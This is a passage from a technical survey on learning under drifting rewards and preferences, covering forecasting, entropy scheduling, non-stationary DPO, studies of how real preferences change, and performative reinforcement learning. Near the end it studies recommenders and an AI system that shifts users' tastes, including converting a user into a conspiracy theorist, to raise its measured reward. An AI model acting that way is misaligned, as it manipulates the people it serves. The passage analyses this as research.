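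### Forecasting the reward to offset the lag

A developer who can't shorten the lag can try to predict the current reward from past rewards. Lee and colleagues fit a trend, such as a straight line, to each action's recent values by least squares. They take this method from Chandak and colleagues' *Optimizing for the Future in Non-Stationary MDPs* (2020), and note that the earlier forecasting work tested it only in bandits and small tasks.

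The simplest forecast extends a straight line through two past rewards. If $x$ is the reward $L$ steps ago and $y$ the reward $2L$ steps ago, the forecast for the current reward is $2x-y$. In the even version of the running example, where rewards change at a constant rate, this forecast would let an assistant with a 100-day lag switch to long answers on time and avoid its entire loss of 4.

Extrapolation can make matters worse in three ways:

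1. **It magnifies estimation errors.** If $x$ and $y$ are each off by up to $e$, the forecast can be off by $3e$. In the even version, the 100-day-old reward is off by $0.04+e$ at most, so the forecast has the better guarantee only if $e$ is below 0.02.
2. **It overshoots after a jump.** Suppose short answers drop from 0.7 to 0.5 while long ones rise from 0.3 to 0.4, and both then stay constant. Short answers remain best, so an assistant that uses the old reward loses nothing. From 100 to 200 days after the jump, however, the forecast is 0.3 for short answers and 0.5 for long ones. The assistant switches to long answers and loses 10 in total.
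3. **It misses turning points.** If the rate of change itself changes by up to $c$ per step, the forecast can be off by $cL^2$. The old reward is off by up to $vL$, so the forecast has the better guarantee only if $cL$ is less than $v$.

The quantity $c$ resembles the curvature measure that Zhang and colleagues use for drifting Markov decision processes. Their measure is zero when rewards and transitions move in a straight line at constant speed. In their simulations of a ring-shaped task, the optimal values moved farther under high curvature, even when total drift was similar. They explain that acceleration and oscillation can make value estimates outdated between updates.

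A limit on drift is not enough to justify forecasting the reward. If a reward has been constant so far and may now move by up to $D$ in either direction, any forecast will miss one of the two extremes by at least $D$. The old reward misses by at most $D$, so no forecast has a smaller worst-case error. Forecasting improves the guarantee only with a further assumption about how the reward changes.

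Lee and colleagues' bound on the forecasting error doesn't show when forecasts help, because it includes a term at least as large as the highest possible value of any action. Forecasting zero for every action would therefore have an equally good guarantee. They argue that the forecasting part of the regret grows more slowly than time, but this requires the number of past estimates in the forecast to fall below one.

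### Adjusting randomness to the drift

A learner can adapt faster when changes occur instead of predicting them. *Tracking Drift*, presented at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, does this with adaptive entropy scheduling. Entropy measures how random a policy is, and many algorithms add it to the reward with a weight $\lambda$ so that the policy keeps exploring. The method raises $\lambda$ when the environment seems to be changing and lowers it when the environment is stable.

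The analysis starts with a learner that assigns probabilities to $K$ actions and shifts them after every round. Let $s_t$ be the step size of the shift, and let $\xi_t$ be the distance that the best policy has moved since the previous round, measured as the sum of the changes in its probabilities. Apart from a starting cost, each round adds at most

$$\frac{a\,\xi_t}{s_t} + b\,s_t + 2\lambda_t\log K$$

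to the bound on dynamic regret, where $a$ and $b$ are constants. Small steps leave the learner behind a moving target, while large steps make it overreact to each round. The entropy weight appears here only as a cost.

The method then ties the step size to the entropy weight by setting $s_t = c\lambda_t$, where $c$ is now a fixed ratio. The cost per round becomes

$$C_1\frac{\xi_t}{\lambda_t} + C_2\lambda_t, \qquad\text{which is smallest at}\qquad \lambda_t = \sqrt{\frac{C_1\xi_t}{C_2}}.$$

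If drift quadruples, the entropy weight doubles. But a higher weight improves tracking only because it brings a larger step size. If the developer could choose the two separately, this bound would be lowest with large steps and no entropy.

For reinforcement learning, the resulting bound grows as $\sqrt{BT}$, where $B$ is the combined budget for rewards and transitions. For a fixed budget, this is slower than $T^{2/3}$, a rate no bandit learner can beat when rewards are noisy. The $\sqrt{BT}$ term assumes exact knowledge of each round's optimal values. A separate term covers estimation errors and can grow in proportion to $T$.

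### A signal for drift and a gap in the proof

A learner can't observe how far the best policy has moved, so by default the method uses temporal-difference errors as a proxy. These are the gaps between a predicted value and the reward received plus the next prediction, and they grow when a change in the environment makes previously accurate predictions wrong. The method takes the 90th percentile of their absolute sizes in each batch of data. Predictions are also wrong early in training, so this signal can be high without any drift.

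The guarantee requires that the stand-in never be smaller than the true drift. *Tracking Drift* proposes calibrating it on simulations with known drift, so that it is large enough with a chosen probability, such as 95%. This probability applies to a single step in a similar simulation. Calibration at 95% therefore doesn't meet the guarantee's requirement, since the stand-in would be expected to be too small on up to 50 of every 1,000 steps.

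The online schedule replaces $\xi_t$ with the average of all drift estimates so far:

$$\lambda_t = \sqrt{\frac{C_1}{C_2}\cdot\frac{\hat A_t}{t}},$$

where $\hat A_t$ is their sum. After a long calm period, this average barely reacts to a single jump. If the first 10,000 estimates are 0.01 and the next is 1, the weight rises by only 0.5%. It rises further only if the signal remains high.

The schedule also violates a condition of the proof, because the lemma behind the bound requires that the step size never falls, and here it falls whenever a new estimate is below the average. After estimates of 0.4 and 0.1, for example, the average drops from 0.4 to 0.25, and the step size drops by about 21%. The paper's appendix suggests using the highest weight so far instead, but its proof of the online guarantee uses the original schedule.

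Never lowering the weight can make its sum over all rounds much larger. Suppose the drift estimate is 1 in the first round and 0 afterward, and $C_1 = C_2$. Over 10,000 rounds, the weights add up to about 200 under the original schedule but to 10,000 if they can't fall.

A short calculation closes the gap without this restriction. If step sizes may fall, the bound gains an extra term, which is at most the sum of all increases in $1/s_t$ multiplied by $R$, the largest possible KL divergence of the best policy from the learner's. $R$ is finite because the analysis keeps every probability above a small minimum. Since $\hat A_t$ never falls, the increases in $\sqrt{t/\hat A_t}$ after the first round add up to at most $\sqrt{T/\hat A_1}$. The extra term is therefore on the order of

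$$R\sqrt{\frac{T}{\hat A_1}}.$$

The bound still grows as $\sqrt T$ for a fixed total drift, provided that the first drift estimate isn't close to zero.

### Results on 12 tasks

*Tracking Drift* tested the schedule on one simple navigation task and 11 simulated robot tasks, using four algorithms (SAC, PPO, SQL and MEow). The environments changed abruptly, linearly, periodically or in a mixture of these, with a steady version as a control. The score is the area under the learning curve, divided by SAC's area in the steady version.

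The table shows the published scores averaged over the three task families and, in the drift columns, also over the four kinds of drift. Recovery time is the share of all training steps needed to return to the earlier performance after abrupt changes. Each cell gives the result without the schedule, then with it.

| Algorithm | Score, steady | Score, drift | Recovery time |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | 1.00, 1.17 | 0.68, 0.90 | 14.0%, 7.7% |
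| PPO | 0.86, 0.90 | 0.63, 0.76 | 12.1%, 8.4% |
| SQL | 0.82, 0.87 | 0.56, 0.76 | 15.7%, 9.7% |
| MEow | 0.94, 1.01 | 0.74, 0.93 | 11.6%, 6.4% |

Recovery was faster for every algorithm on every task. But scores also rose without drift, by a quarter to three quarters as much as with drift, so part of the benefit must come from better general tuning. The published tables of scores and recovery times don't include variation between runs.

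A further comparison tested the parts of the method separately. Across the drifting tasks, the full method scored 0.84, a version without the tie between step size and entropy weight scored 0.82, and a version with a fixed entropy weight scored 0.78. Two thirds of the improvement over the fixed weight therefore remained without the tie, which is what produces the tracking benefit in the theory. The fixed weight also scored well above the unmodified algorithms, which averaged 0.65 in the main results, so the size of the gain depends heavily on the baseline.

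### Why the scaling differs from that for a fixed old reward

The square-root rule does not apply to choosing the optimization strength for a fixed old reward, where the best penalty weight was $1/\eta = D/\sqrt{2C}$ and $C$ is the divergence of the current best policy from the reference. If drift quadruples, this weight also quadruples, whereas the entropy weight in adaptive scheduling only doubles.

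The difference comes from how drift enters each bound. Writing $\lambda$ for $1/\eta$, the bound for a fixed old reward is

$$\frac{D^2}{2\lambda} + C\lambda.$$

Drift is squared here, whereas in adaptive scheduling the loss from tracking is proportional to how far the best policy has moved. The best weight in adaptive scheduling therefore grows only as the square root of that distance.

The weights also serve different purposes. For a fixed policy, the penalty limits reliance on a reward that may be wrong, while in adaptive scheduling, a higher weight speeds up learning from new feedback. A deployed model that no longer learns doesn't benefit from this, so the square-root rule is not a reason to make its answers more random as its reward estimate ages.

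### Larger or smaller steps under drift

Zhang and colleagues give the opposite advice on step size. Their method estimates drift and curvature from recent experience, then lowers the learning rate and strengthens regularization as these estimates rise. When the two best actions are nearly tied, it also slows updates to the target network, a lagging copy of the value estimate that serves as a training target.

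They tested it on four control tasks with noisy drift, using three algorithms on each. In all 12 combinations, both the area under the learning curve and the final reward were better than with fixed settings. For one algorithm on Lunar Lander, a simulated landing task, the final reward was 263, compared with 105 with fixed settings. But halfway through training, two of the three algorithms on that task were still behind their fixed-setting versions. The results table gives no measure of spread.

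A simple model shows when each response makes sense. Suppose a learner moves its reward estimate a fraction $s$ of the way toward each new observation. If the reward drifts steadily by $v$ per step, the estimate lags behind by about $v/s$. If single observations have a standard deviation of $\sigma$, noise adds an error of about $\sigma\sqrt{s/2}$. The sum is smallest at

$$s = 2\left(\frac{v}{\sigma}\right)^{2/3}.$$

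If drift is eight times as fast, the step size should be four times as large, and if there is eight times as much noise, it should be a quarter as large. Either drift or noise can cause large prediction errors, so a learner that responds only to the size of the errors can adjust its step size in the wrong direction.

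## Language models trained on preferences that drift

Developers usually train a language model on a stored set of comparisons, which people may have made over months or years. The Bradley–Terry formula does not include the dates of the comparisons, but a developer who knows the dates can give the older comparisons less weight, and several groups have studied how much this helps.

### Learning from comparisons instead of payouts

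The bandit bounds assume the learner sees a reward for each action it takes. In a dueling bandit, the learner picks two actions at each step and sees only which one wins. *ANACONDA* (2022) defines dynamic regret for this problem relative to each step's Condorcet winner, the action that beats every other action with probability greater than one half at that step.

Saha and Gupta (2021), in *Optimal and Efficient Dynamic Regret Algorithms for Non-Stationary Dueling Bandits*, prove that the loss grows at the same rate as with payouts. Apart from logarithmic factors, the lowest regret that any learner can guarantee with $K$ actions is on the order of

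$$V_T^{1/3}K^{1/3}T^{2/3},$$

where $V_T$ now limits the total change in the win probabilities. If the preferences switch only $S$ times, it is $\sqrt{SKT}$.

A budget on changes in the rewards also limits changes in the win probabilities. If the rewards are Bradley–Terry scores, the gap between two of them changes by at most twice the largest change in any reward. The Bradley–Terry curve has a slope of at most 1/4, so no win probability can change by more than half the largest reward change.

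For language models, *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) proves a regret bound under preferences that vary over time. But it bounds only static regret.

### Discounting old comparisons

A dueling bandit algorithm chooses what to compare next, but a developer with a stored dataset can only use past comparisons. In *Right Now, Wrong Then*, Son, Bankes and colleagues (2025) propose a method for stored data. It builds on direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. As derived earlier, for the best policy under a KL penalty, the reward equals the log ratio $\log(\pi(a)/\pi_0(a))$ divided by $\eta$, plus a constant. Substituting this into the Bradley–Terry formula gives the probability that one reply beats another in terms of the policy alone. Training then adjusts the policy to maximize the probability of the recorded choices.

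Non-stationary DPO also requires the date $t_i$ of each comparison. If $T$ is the current date and $a_i$ beat $b_i$ in comparison $i$, the method minimizes

$$-\sum_i \gamma^{\,T-t_i-1}\, \log P_\pi(a_i \text{ beats } b_i),$$

where the discount $\gamma$ is between 0 and 1. As $\gamma$ approaches 1, the method becomes ordinary DPO. With a discount of 0.95, a comparison loses half its weight about every 14 steps. The effect is similar to that of a sliding window, except that old comparisons fade out gradually. *Overcoming State Inertia* (2025) uses decaying weights within a single long conversation, where the user's wishes can change from one turn to the next.

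### The regret theorem and its assumptions

Son and colleagues measure regret on date $T$ only, as the current reward of the best KL-penalized policy minus that of the trained policy. With $n$ comparisons and $d$ features, their theorem sets the discount to

$$\gamma = 1-\sqrt{\frac{B_T}{dT}}$$

and gives a regret on the order of

$$d\,B_T^{1/2}\,n^{-1/4},$$

leaving out logarithms. For preferences that never change, standard methods achieve $n^{-1/2}$. Halving the bound therefore takes 16 times as many comparisons with drift but only four times as many without.

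The theorem has five main assumptions:

- The policy is log-linear, which means that the logarithm of each reply's probability is a weighted sum of known features plus a normalizing constant. This describes a language model only if training changes nothing but the weights on its final features.
- The developer knows the variation budget $B_T$, a limit on the total distance that the best policy's parameters move.
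- The reference policy's replies vary in every direction of the feature space, so that the comparisons contain information about every feature.
- Each time step has a similar number of comparisons. The dataset can therefore grow only by covering a longer period.
- The features, parameters and rewards are bounded.

The guarantee is weak for language models because of the number of features. With 4,000 features, a budget of 1 and 10,000 comparisons, the expression above is 400 before constants, but regret can't exceed 1 when the reward is between 0 and 1.

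The budget $B_T$ also depends on the optimization strength $\eta$. In a log-linear model, the best policy's parameters equal the reference policy's parameters plus $\eta$ times the vector of people's tastes. Doubling $\eta$ therefore doubles $B_T$ for the same change in tastes. This weakens the guarantee but doesn't necessarily increase the actual loss.

More seriously, the theorem can't hold as stated. Suppose tastes stay constant while people make the comparisons, then change on the last step, just before the evaluation. No method can learn about the change from those comparisons, so the regret doesn't shrink as $n$ grows, but the theorem's bound shrinks toward zero for any fixed budget.

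The error is in an inequality that leaves out the sizes of the individual changes and so holds only if the changes are spread over the period. If no single change is much larger than the average, $B_T/T$, the rest of the proof gives the stated bound.

With this extra assumption, a different discount gives a better rate. Leaving out constants and the number of features, noise contributes $\sqrt{1-\gamma}$ to the bound and drift contributes $B_T/(T(1-\gamma))$. The two are equal when

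$$1-\gamma = \left(\frac{B_T}{T}\right)^{2/3},$$

and each is then $(B_T/T)^{1/3}$, the same loss per step as for a bandit learner with the best window. The gain is small over moderate periods. With one feature, a budget of 1 and 10,000 steps, the sum falls from 0.11 to 0.09.

Any change after date $T$ adds to the loss. Let $R$ be the regret on date $T$, $D$ the largest change in any reward since then, and $C$ the KL divergence of date $T$'s best policy from the reference policy. By the same argument as for the $2D$ bound, the later loss against the best action is at most

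$$R + \frac{C}{\eta} + 2D.$$

The middle term is needed because the KL penalty also constrains the theorem's comparator. Collecting more comparisons from before date $T$ shrinks only $R$.

### Experiments with simulated drift

Son and colleagues first tested the method on an artificial problem with 16 actions and eight features. The best policy's parameters stayed constant for 33 steps, rotated by 90 degrees over the next 33, and then stayed constant. Each of the 100 steps had 20 comparisons, and the evaluation used 100 new ones from step 101.

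The method stayed above 80% accuracy on these new comparisons with any discount from 0.5 to 0.97, while ordinary DPO did worst. The parameters travel a distance of about 3.1 during the rotation, so the theorem's formula gives a discount of 0.94, which is within the successful range. A sliding window of 33 steps reached similar accuracy but took more training steps.

The other experiments used Llama-2-7B, an open language model from Meta. In the first, the experimenters spread 10,000 pairs of replies randomly over 100 steps. Two existing reward models supplied the preference labels, PairRM before a change point and ArmoRM after it. The experimenters placed the change at step 51, 66 or 81, and varied the two models' rate of disagreement between 50% and 100% of pairs. The test used ArmoRM's labels on 500 other pairs.

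When preferences change late, few comparisons have the new labels, but discounting gives those comparisons much more weight. The table shows their share of the total weight.

| Change point | Share of weight, ordinary DPO | Share of weight, discount of 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| Step 51 | 50% | 93% |
| Step 66 | 35% | 84% |
| Step 81 | 20% | 65% |

Where the reward models disagree, ordinary DPO therefore learns mostly the old preference when the change comes at step 66 or 81. Non-stationary DPO stayed above 50% accuracy throughout, and its lead over the standard methods reached about 20 points when the change was late and most labels differed. It did about as well as ordinary DPO when at most 70% of the labels differed, and matched it on data with no change.

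In the second experiment, the labels switched from a helpfulness score to a safety score. For these runs, Son and colleagues calculated the discount from the known date of the change. With a change at step 80, their formula gives a discount of 0.77, which leaves less than 1% of the weight for comparisons from before the change. A developer who knew the date could discard those comparisons, so these results don't show how well the method handles an unknown change. When the labels changed gradually, the method still beat ordinary DPO by more than 10 points.

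The third experiment used survey answers about global issues. Preferences shifted gradually from those of people in the United States to those of people in Germany, Japan or Brazil. The experimenters kept only answers whose popularity differed by at least 20 percentage points between the two countries. Accuracy was above 60% with discounting and around 55% without it. Adding the date to the prompt, so that the model could learn the trend itself, didn't help much.

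### Accuracy and optimization strength

In all these experiments, accuracy is the share of held-out pairs that the policy ranks correctly, meaning that training raised the probability of the preferred reply more than that of the other reply, relative to the reference policy. None of the experiments scored replies generated by the trained models.

This metric can't reveal over-optimization. For the exact KL-penalized policy, the difference between the two log ratios is $\eta\,(r(a)-r(b))$, which has the same sign at every positive strength $\eta$. A policy that barely departs from the reference therefore has the same accuracy as one that is almost greedy. In the earlier example of chatty, plain and useless answers, the old reward ranks two of the three pairs correctly, so accuracy stays at 67% as the strength increases, while the true reward rises from 0.53 to 0.77 and then falls to 0.70.

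Son and colleagues also kept the KL weight at 0.1 in every language-model run, which corresponds to an optimization strength of 10. None of these studies, including their simulations and the surveys of real users below, varies both the age of the reward and the optimization strength. Son and colleagues' datasets have labels from an older and a newer reward model, so they would suit the earlier suggestion to switch gold models after training the reward model.

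### Updating the reference policy

If the reference policy never changes, the KL penalty pulls every new policy back toward the same old behavior. *ATLAS* (Jeon, Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) describes a version of DPO that replaces the reference policy during training. A new policy becomes the reference only if it scores better on the task and stays within a KL limit of the one it replaces.

For an idealized version with drifting Bradley–Terry preferences and a known budget $V_T$, they give a dynamic regret on the order of

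$$T^\kappa V_T + T^{1-\kappa/2} + T^{1-\kappa} + V_T,$$

leaving out logarithms. With a fixed budget, the best choice of $\kappa$ is 2/3, which gives the familiar $T^{2/3}$. They note that the theory doesn't model the acceptance rule or the other approximations in their actual system.

Replacing the reference can also preserve old preferences. If each day's policy becomes the next day's reference, the policy after $t$ days is proportional to

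$$\pi_0(a)\,e^{\eta\,(r_1(a)+\dots+r_t(a))},$$

so the first day's reward counts as much as the latest one. In the jump version of the running example, short answers build up a lead for 500 days, and the new rewards need another 500 days to cancel it. At a strength of 1, the assistant loses about 200 over the 1,000 days, as much as the policy frozen on day 0, although it always trains on the exact current rewards. A guarantee for drifting preferences therefore has to rule out this buildup, for example by keeping every action's probability above a minimum.

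### How fast real preferences change

To use the bounds, a developer needs to know how much the rewards of different kinds of replies change. None of the studies of real people measures this directly, but several provide related evidence.

In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) resurveyed 530 people from 52 countries who had rated chatbot replies in 2023. In September 2025, about 22 months later, the participants reread their own descriptions of how an AI should behave, and 92% agreed that these still reflected their preferences. Nearly half made edits, but most were small. The wish for personalized guidance was the only theme that became significantly more common, rising from 42% to 50% of participants. Over the same period, the share who used language models daily rose from 5% to 32%. However, it is easy to agree with one's own earlier statement, and opinions of particular replies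 may change while broad principles stay the same.

The study also tested models trained on the 2023 ratings. Participants saw four replies to the same prompt without knowing which model wrote each one. They chose the model trained on everyone's ratings 28.5% of the time, a version that also learned each person's preferences 31.8% of the time, and the base model without this training 22.0% of the time. Training on the old ratings was therefore still better than not training on them.

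Kirk and colleagues didn't train a model on 2025 preferences for comparison, so their results don't show how much value was lost by training on older ratings. The trained models also wrote longer replies, and adjusting for length removed much of the advantage of training on everyone's ratings. A general preference for longer replies may be more stable than other preferences.

In *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) found a large rise in people's standards. They analyzed 1.26 million votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare replies from two anonymous models, and used only models that stayed the same from May 2023 to August 2024. For the same pair of models, the share of votes for "both are bad" rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, compared with an average of 17.1%. It also rose among voters whose votes spanned at least a month, so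 a changing audience can't explain all of the increase. The increase remained after adjusting for the language, content and difficulty of the prompts.

People's rankings of the models hardly changed. In 2024, the stronger model's share of votes that picked a winner had a trend of 0.00 points a month (standard error 0.13). With a reward of 1 for an acceptable reply, average rewards fell by about 0.2 a year, but most of that fall was common to all models. Such shared changes use up the variation budget without affecting regret. Chen and colleagues estimated the monthly change from other models' votes and subtracted it, which reduced the average trend for a model from 1.40 points a month to 0.19.

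People's style preferences can change while their ranking of models stays the same, because each model's replies mix many styles. For example, a growing preference for short answers on some questions could cancel out a growing preference for long ones on others.

The questions people ask change too. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) reports long-term shifts in the topics and uses of prompts on Chatbot Arena. In its simulation, such shifts made rankings unreliable when older models were removed from the site and their scores stopped updating. A change in the mix of prompts doesn't by itself make a policy worse if it chooses well for each prompt, but the policy can do worse if users move to prompts that its training barely covered.

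Repeated judgments also differ for reasons other than drift. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a person whose scores for two options always differ by 1.4 still picks the lower-scoring one about 20% of the time. *Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025) reports a study in which 404 participants judged who should receive a donated kidney, in three to five sessions within about two weeks. They departed from their usual answer to a repeated question 6% to 20% of the time, which could result from stable preferences and noisy choices.

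Evidence of drift requires disagreement between answers to grow with the time between them. Keswani and colleagues found a weak pattern like this when they fitted a separate model to each session: the correlation between the models' agreement and the time between sessions was −0.12. For the least consistent participants, a model trained on one session also made more errors on later questions, and the increase was significant for three of the four training sessions. Some of these changes may reflect fatigue or simpler decision rules, and the study's two weeks are short compared with the time a deployed model stays in use.

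In *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard* (2026), experts rescored the same proposals after about three months. Of the scores, 37.5% were unchanged, 37.5% rose by one point and 25% fell by one, so the average rose by only an eighth of a point even though most scores changed. The percentages are all multiples of 12.5, so the sample may have been as small as eight scores.

In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) recommend asking raters the same question more than once and giving little or no weight to answers that don't reflect a real opinion. In their analysis of two datasets, excluding the least consistent raters reversed the majority's judgment of harm for 18.6% of prompts. The questions need to be repeated within a short time, because a rater who changes an answer after a year may have changed their mind, and the developer would then want to keep the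 newer answer.

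## Policies that change the preferences they are scored on

The bounds in the earlier sections assume that the policy does not affect how rewards change. *Performative Reinforcement Learning with Linear Markov Decision Process* (2024) notes that theories of changing rewards typically make this assumption. Recommenders and chatbots may violate it, because what they show people can change what people like. In that case, dynamic regret compares the policy with the best actions under preferences that the policy helped to create.

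### A recommender that changes its users' tastes

Suppose a recommender shows its users either science or celebrity gossip each day. At first, science is worth 0.8 to them and gossip 0.5. Ten straight days of gossip permanently change their tastes, so that gossip is worth 0.6 and science 0.2.

A recommender that always shows gossip loses 0.3 a day for ten days and nothing afterwards. Over 1,000 days, its dynamic regret is 3 and its static regret is zero. But its total reward is only 599, compared with 800 for a recommender that always shows science, so its true loss is 201. The loss is 300 when measured by the users' original tastes.

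Regret can also rank policies in the wrong order. A recommender that shows science but switches to gossip every 20th day never changes anyone's tastes. Its dynamic regret is 15, five times that of the gossip policy, even though it earns more reward (785). This couldn't happen on a fixed path of rewards, where both policies have the same comparator. Here, the comparator earns 602 on the path that the gossip policy creates and 800 on the path that the mostly-science policy creates.

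### Letting the comparator change the rewards

Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, point out that a learner can achieve low regret by making its competitors look bad. They propose policy regret, which gives the comparator the rewards that its own actions would have produced. If $r_t(x_1,\dots,x_t)$ is the reward at step $t$ after the whole sequence of actions up to that step, then

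$$\text{policy regret} = \max_y \sum_{t=1}^T r_t(y,\dots,y) - \sum_{t=1}^T r_t(x_1,\dots,x_t),$$

averaged over any randomness in the learner's choices. For the gossip policy, this is 201. If past actions don't affect rewards, policy regret equals static regret.

Arora and colleagues prove that no learner can guarantee low policy regret in general. In their example, one particular first action causes a loss at every later step. A learner that picks this action with probability $p$ has a policy regret of at least $pT$. Its ordinary regret is zero, because after the first step all actions have the same loss.

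Learning becomes possible if rewards depend only on the current action and the last $m$. The learner repeats each choice for a batch of $\tau$ steps. After the first $m$ steps of a batch, the rewards are the same as if it had always made that choice. An ordinary bandit algorithm then treats each batch as one round and learns from its average reward. If the algorithm's regret over $J$ rounds is at most $R(J)$, the policy regret is at most

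$$\tau R\!\left(\frac{T}{\tau}\right) + \frac{Tm}{\tau} + \tau.$$

When $R(J)$ grows as $\sqrt J$, batches of about $T^{1/3}$ steps give a policy regret on the order of $T^{2/3}$. For a million steps, ignoring constants, each batch is 100 steps long. The first two terms are then 10,000 and $10{,}000m$, compared with an ordinary regret of 1,000. In the recommender example, the method would work only if the old tastes came back after enough days of science.

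*Learning in Markov Games with Adaptive Adversaries* (Nguyen-Tang and Arora, 2024) studies an opponent who responds to the learner's policy in a task with changing states. It shows that efficient learning is impossible if the opponent's memory is unlimited or if the rule behind the responses changes over time. The second condition matters for human preferences, which may drift on their own as well as respond to the policy. If the opponent has limited memory, follows a fixed rule and responds similarly to similar policies, policy regret can grow as slowly as $\sqrt T$. *Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games* (Arora, 2026) proves the same rate, with a matching lower bound, when the learner sees only part of the state. It also covers opponents whose memory fades gradually, which probably describes human tastes better than a sharp cutoff does.

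### Retraining toward a stable policy

Developers usually respond to changed preferences by retraining, and performative reinforcement learning studies where repeated retraining leads. In *Performative Reinforcement Learning*, Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic (2022) let both the rewards and the transitions depend on the deployed policy. They call a policy performatively stable if it is the best policy for the environment it creates, and performatively optimal if it gets the most reward when every policy is evaluated in the environment it creates. In the recommender example, always showing gossip and always showing science are both stable in the long run, but only the science policy is optimal.

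Their example has two actions. If the policy takes action $a$ with probability $\theta$, the rewards are $\tfrac12-\varepsilon\theta$ for $a$ and $\tfrac12+\varepsilon\theta$ for $b$. Always taking $b$ is stable and earns 0.5. Taking $a$ a quarter of the time raises the reward for $b$, so the policy earns $\tfrac12+\varepsilon/8$, or 0.525 if $\varepsilon$ is 0.2. Under the rewards each policy creates, the policy that earns more has a regret of 0.025 per step and the stable policy has none.

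Low ordinary regret still provides a guarantee when a policy influences the preferences it is scored on. For prediction problems, *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) proves that if a learner's average regret is small, a random mixture of the models it has used is nearly stable. Mandal (2026), in *Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning*, finds that this also holds for reinforcement learning if only the rewards respond to the policy. If the transitions respond too, there are tasks in which every mixture of policies stays a fixed distance from stability. But stability has the same weakness as ordinary regret, since both score the alternative policy without counting the effects of its own influence.

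Chen and Huang (2025), in *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning*, look for the optimal policy instead by estimating how performance changes when they vary the deployed policy slightly. They prove that this method reaches a nearly optimal policy in a reasonable time if the regularization, a reward for randomness, is strong enough compared with the environment's response to the policy. In a live product, each estimate would require trying slightly different policies on real users and waiting to see how their preferences change.

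### Optimization strength under influence

Influence also changes the $2D$ cap on the loss from stronger optimization. Let $m(\pi)$ be the share of probability that policy $\pi$ has moved relative to the reference policy, and let $r_\pi$ be the rewards after people have responded to $\pi$. Suppose every action's reward in $r_\pi$ is within $D_0 + \kappa\, m(\pi)$ of its old reward, where $D_0$ is the drift that would happen anyway and $\kappa$ measures how strongly people respond. Mandal and colleagues make a similar assumption about how far rewards can move when the policy changes.

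Let $\pi_1$ be the policy at a lower strength and $\pi_2$ the policy at a higher one. The old reward of $\pi_2$ is at least as high, so

$$r_{\pi_2}(\pi_2) \ge r_{\text{old}}(\pi_2) - D_0 - \kappa m(\pi_2) \ge r_{\text{old}}(\pi_1) - D_0 - \kappa m(\pi_2) \ge r_{\pi_1}(\pi_1) - 2D_0 - \kappa\bigl(m(\pi_1)+m(\pi_2)\bigr).$$

If $\pi_1$ is the reference policy, $m(\pi_1)$ is zero and the loss is at most $2D_0+\kappa m(\pi_2)$. This cap rises with strength, because a stronger policy never moves less probability. For old rewards between 0 and 1, the share moved at strength $\eta$ is at most

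$$\max_q\left(\frac{q\,e^\eta}{q\,e^\eta+1-q} - q\right) = \tanh\!\left(\frac{\eta}{4}\right),$$

where $q$ is the reference probability of the actions that gain. The table uses $D_0 = 0.1$ and $\kappa = 0.4$.

| Strength | Largest share moved | Cap on loss relative to the reference |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24% | 0.30 |
| 5 | 85% | 0.54 |
| 10 | 99% | 0.59 |
| Infinite | 100% | 0.60 |

The cap levels off at $2D_0+\kappa$ because a policy can move at most all of its probability. It levels off only if people's response to the policy settles. If $\kappa$ instead grew by 0.001 for each day in service, the cap for a fully optimized policy would reach 1 after 800 days and no longer guarantee anything.

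Retraining on current rewards doesn't remove the problem. Suppose users tire of whichever topic they see most. If a recommender shows topic 1 with probability $p$, the topics are worth $0.7-0.4p$ and $0.3+0.4p$. The developer repeatedly measures these rewards and trains a new policy on them, with a reference policy that shows both topics equally often. The next probability is

$$p' = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\eta(0.4-0.8p)}}.$$

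A change in $p$ changes $p'$ by at most $0.2\eta$ times as much. Below a strength of 5, retraining therefore converges to an even mixture, which earns 0.5. Above 5, each retraining overcorrects. At a strength of 10, the policy eventually alternates between showing topic 1 about 2% and 98% of the time, and earns only 0.32. Each training run uses rewards that are exactly right for the old policy but wrong once users have responded to the new one.

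Mandal and colleagues likewise guarantee convergence only with enough regularization, but their condition is far stricter. With one state, fixed transitions, a discount factor of 0.9 and a response of only 0.01 in their measure, the penalty weight must exceed 2,400. With two actions, a penalty that large keeps each action's probability within 0.01 percentage points of 50%. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so retraining may converge with a much weaker penalty.

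Wolf and colleagues apply the same theory to repeated rounds of training on human feedback. In their setting, the policy changes the mix of replies that the reward model has to score, but not people's preferences. A small change in the reward model can lead to a very different policy, so they conclude that the usual convergence guarantee generally doesn't hold.

### Which of a person's preferences should count

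Policy regret and performative optimality both use the rewards people have at the time, including any that the system has changed. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) makes this choice explicit with dynamic-reward Markov decision processes. These add a set of cognitive states, each with its own reward function, to the usual states and actions. An action can change the person's cognitive state, and we can use each reward function to evaluate any action, including one taken in a different cognitive state.

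In their main example, an AI system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. At first, Bob rates doing nothing at 10 per step and conspiracy content at −100. After he becomes a conspiracy theorist, he rates the content at 100 and doing nothing at −100. Over three steps, showing him the content earns −100, 100 and 100, for a total of 100, while doing nothing earns 30. A system that maximizes the sum of the rewards Bob assigns at each step therefore converts him, against his initial wishes.

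Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives:

| Objective | Reward that scores each step | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time | The person's reward at that step | Favors changing people so that they give higher scores |
| Final | The person's reward at the end | Ignores all earlier objections |
| Initial | The person's reward at the start | Can lock in old preferences |
| Natural shifts | Rewards the person would have had without the system | Gives up on improving on that path, and can still favor influence |
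| Constrained real-time | Current reward, with no influence on preferences allowed | Often permits little beyond inaction |
| Myopic | Current reward, looking one step ahead | Can still favor influence, and limits what the system can do |
| Privileged | One reward chosen as the correct one | Someone has to choose it |
| ParetoUD | Every reward the person could come to have, none of which may rate the system worse than inaction | Often permits only inaction |

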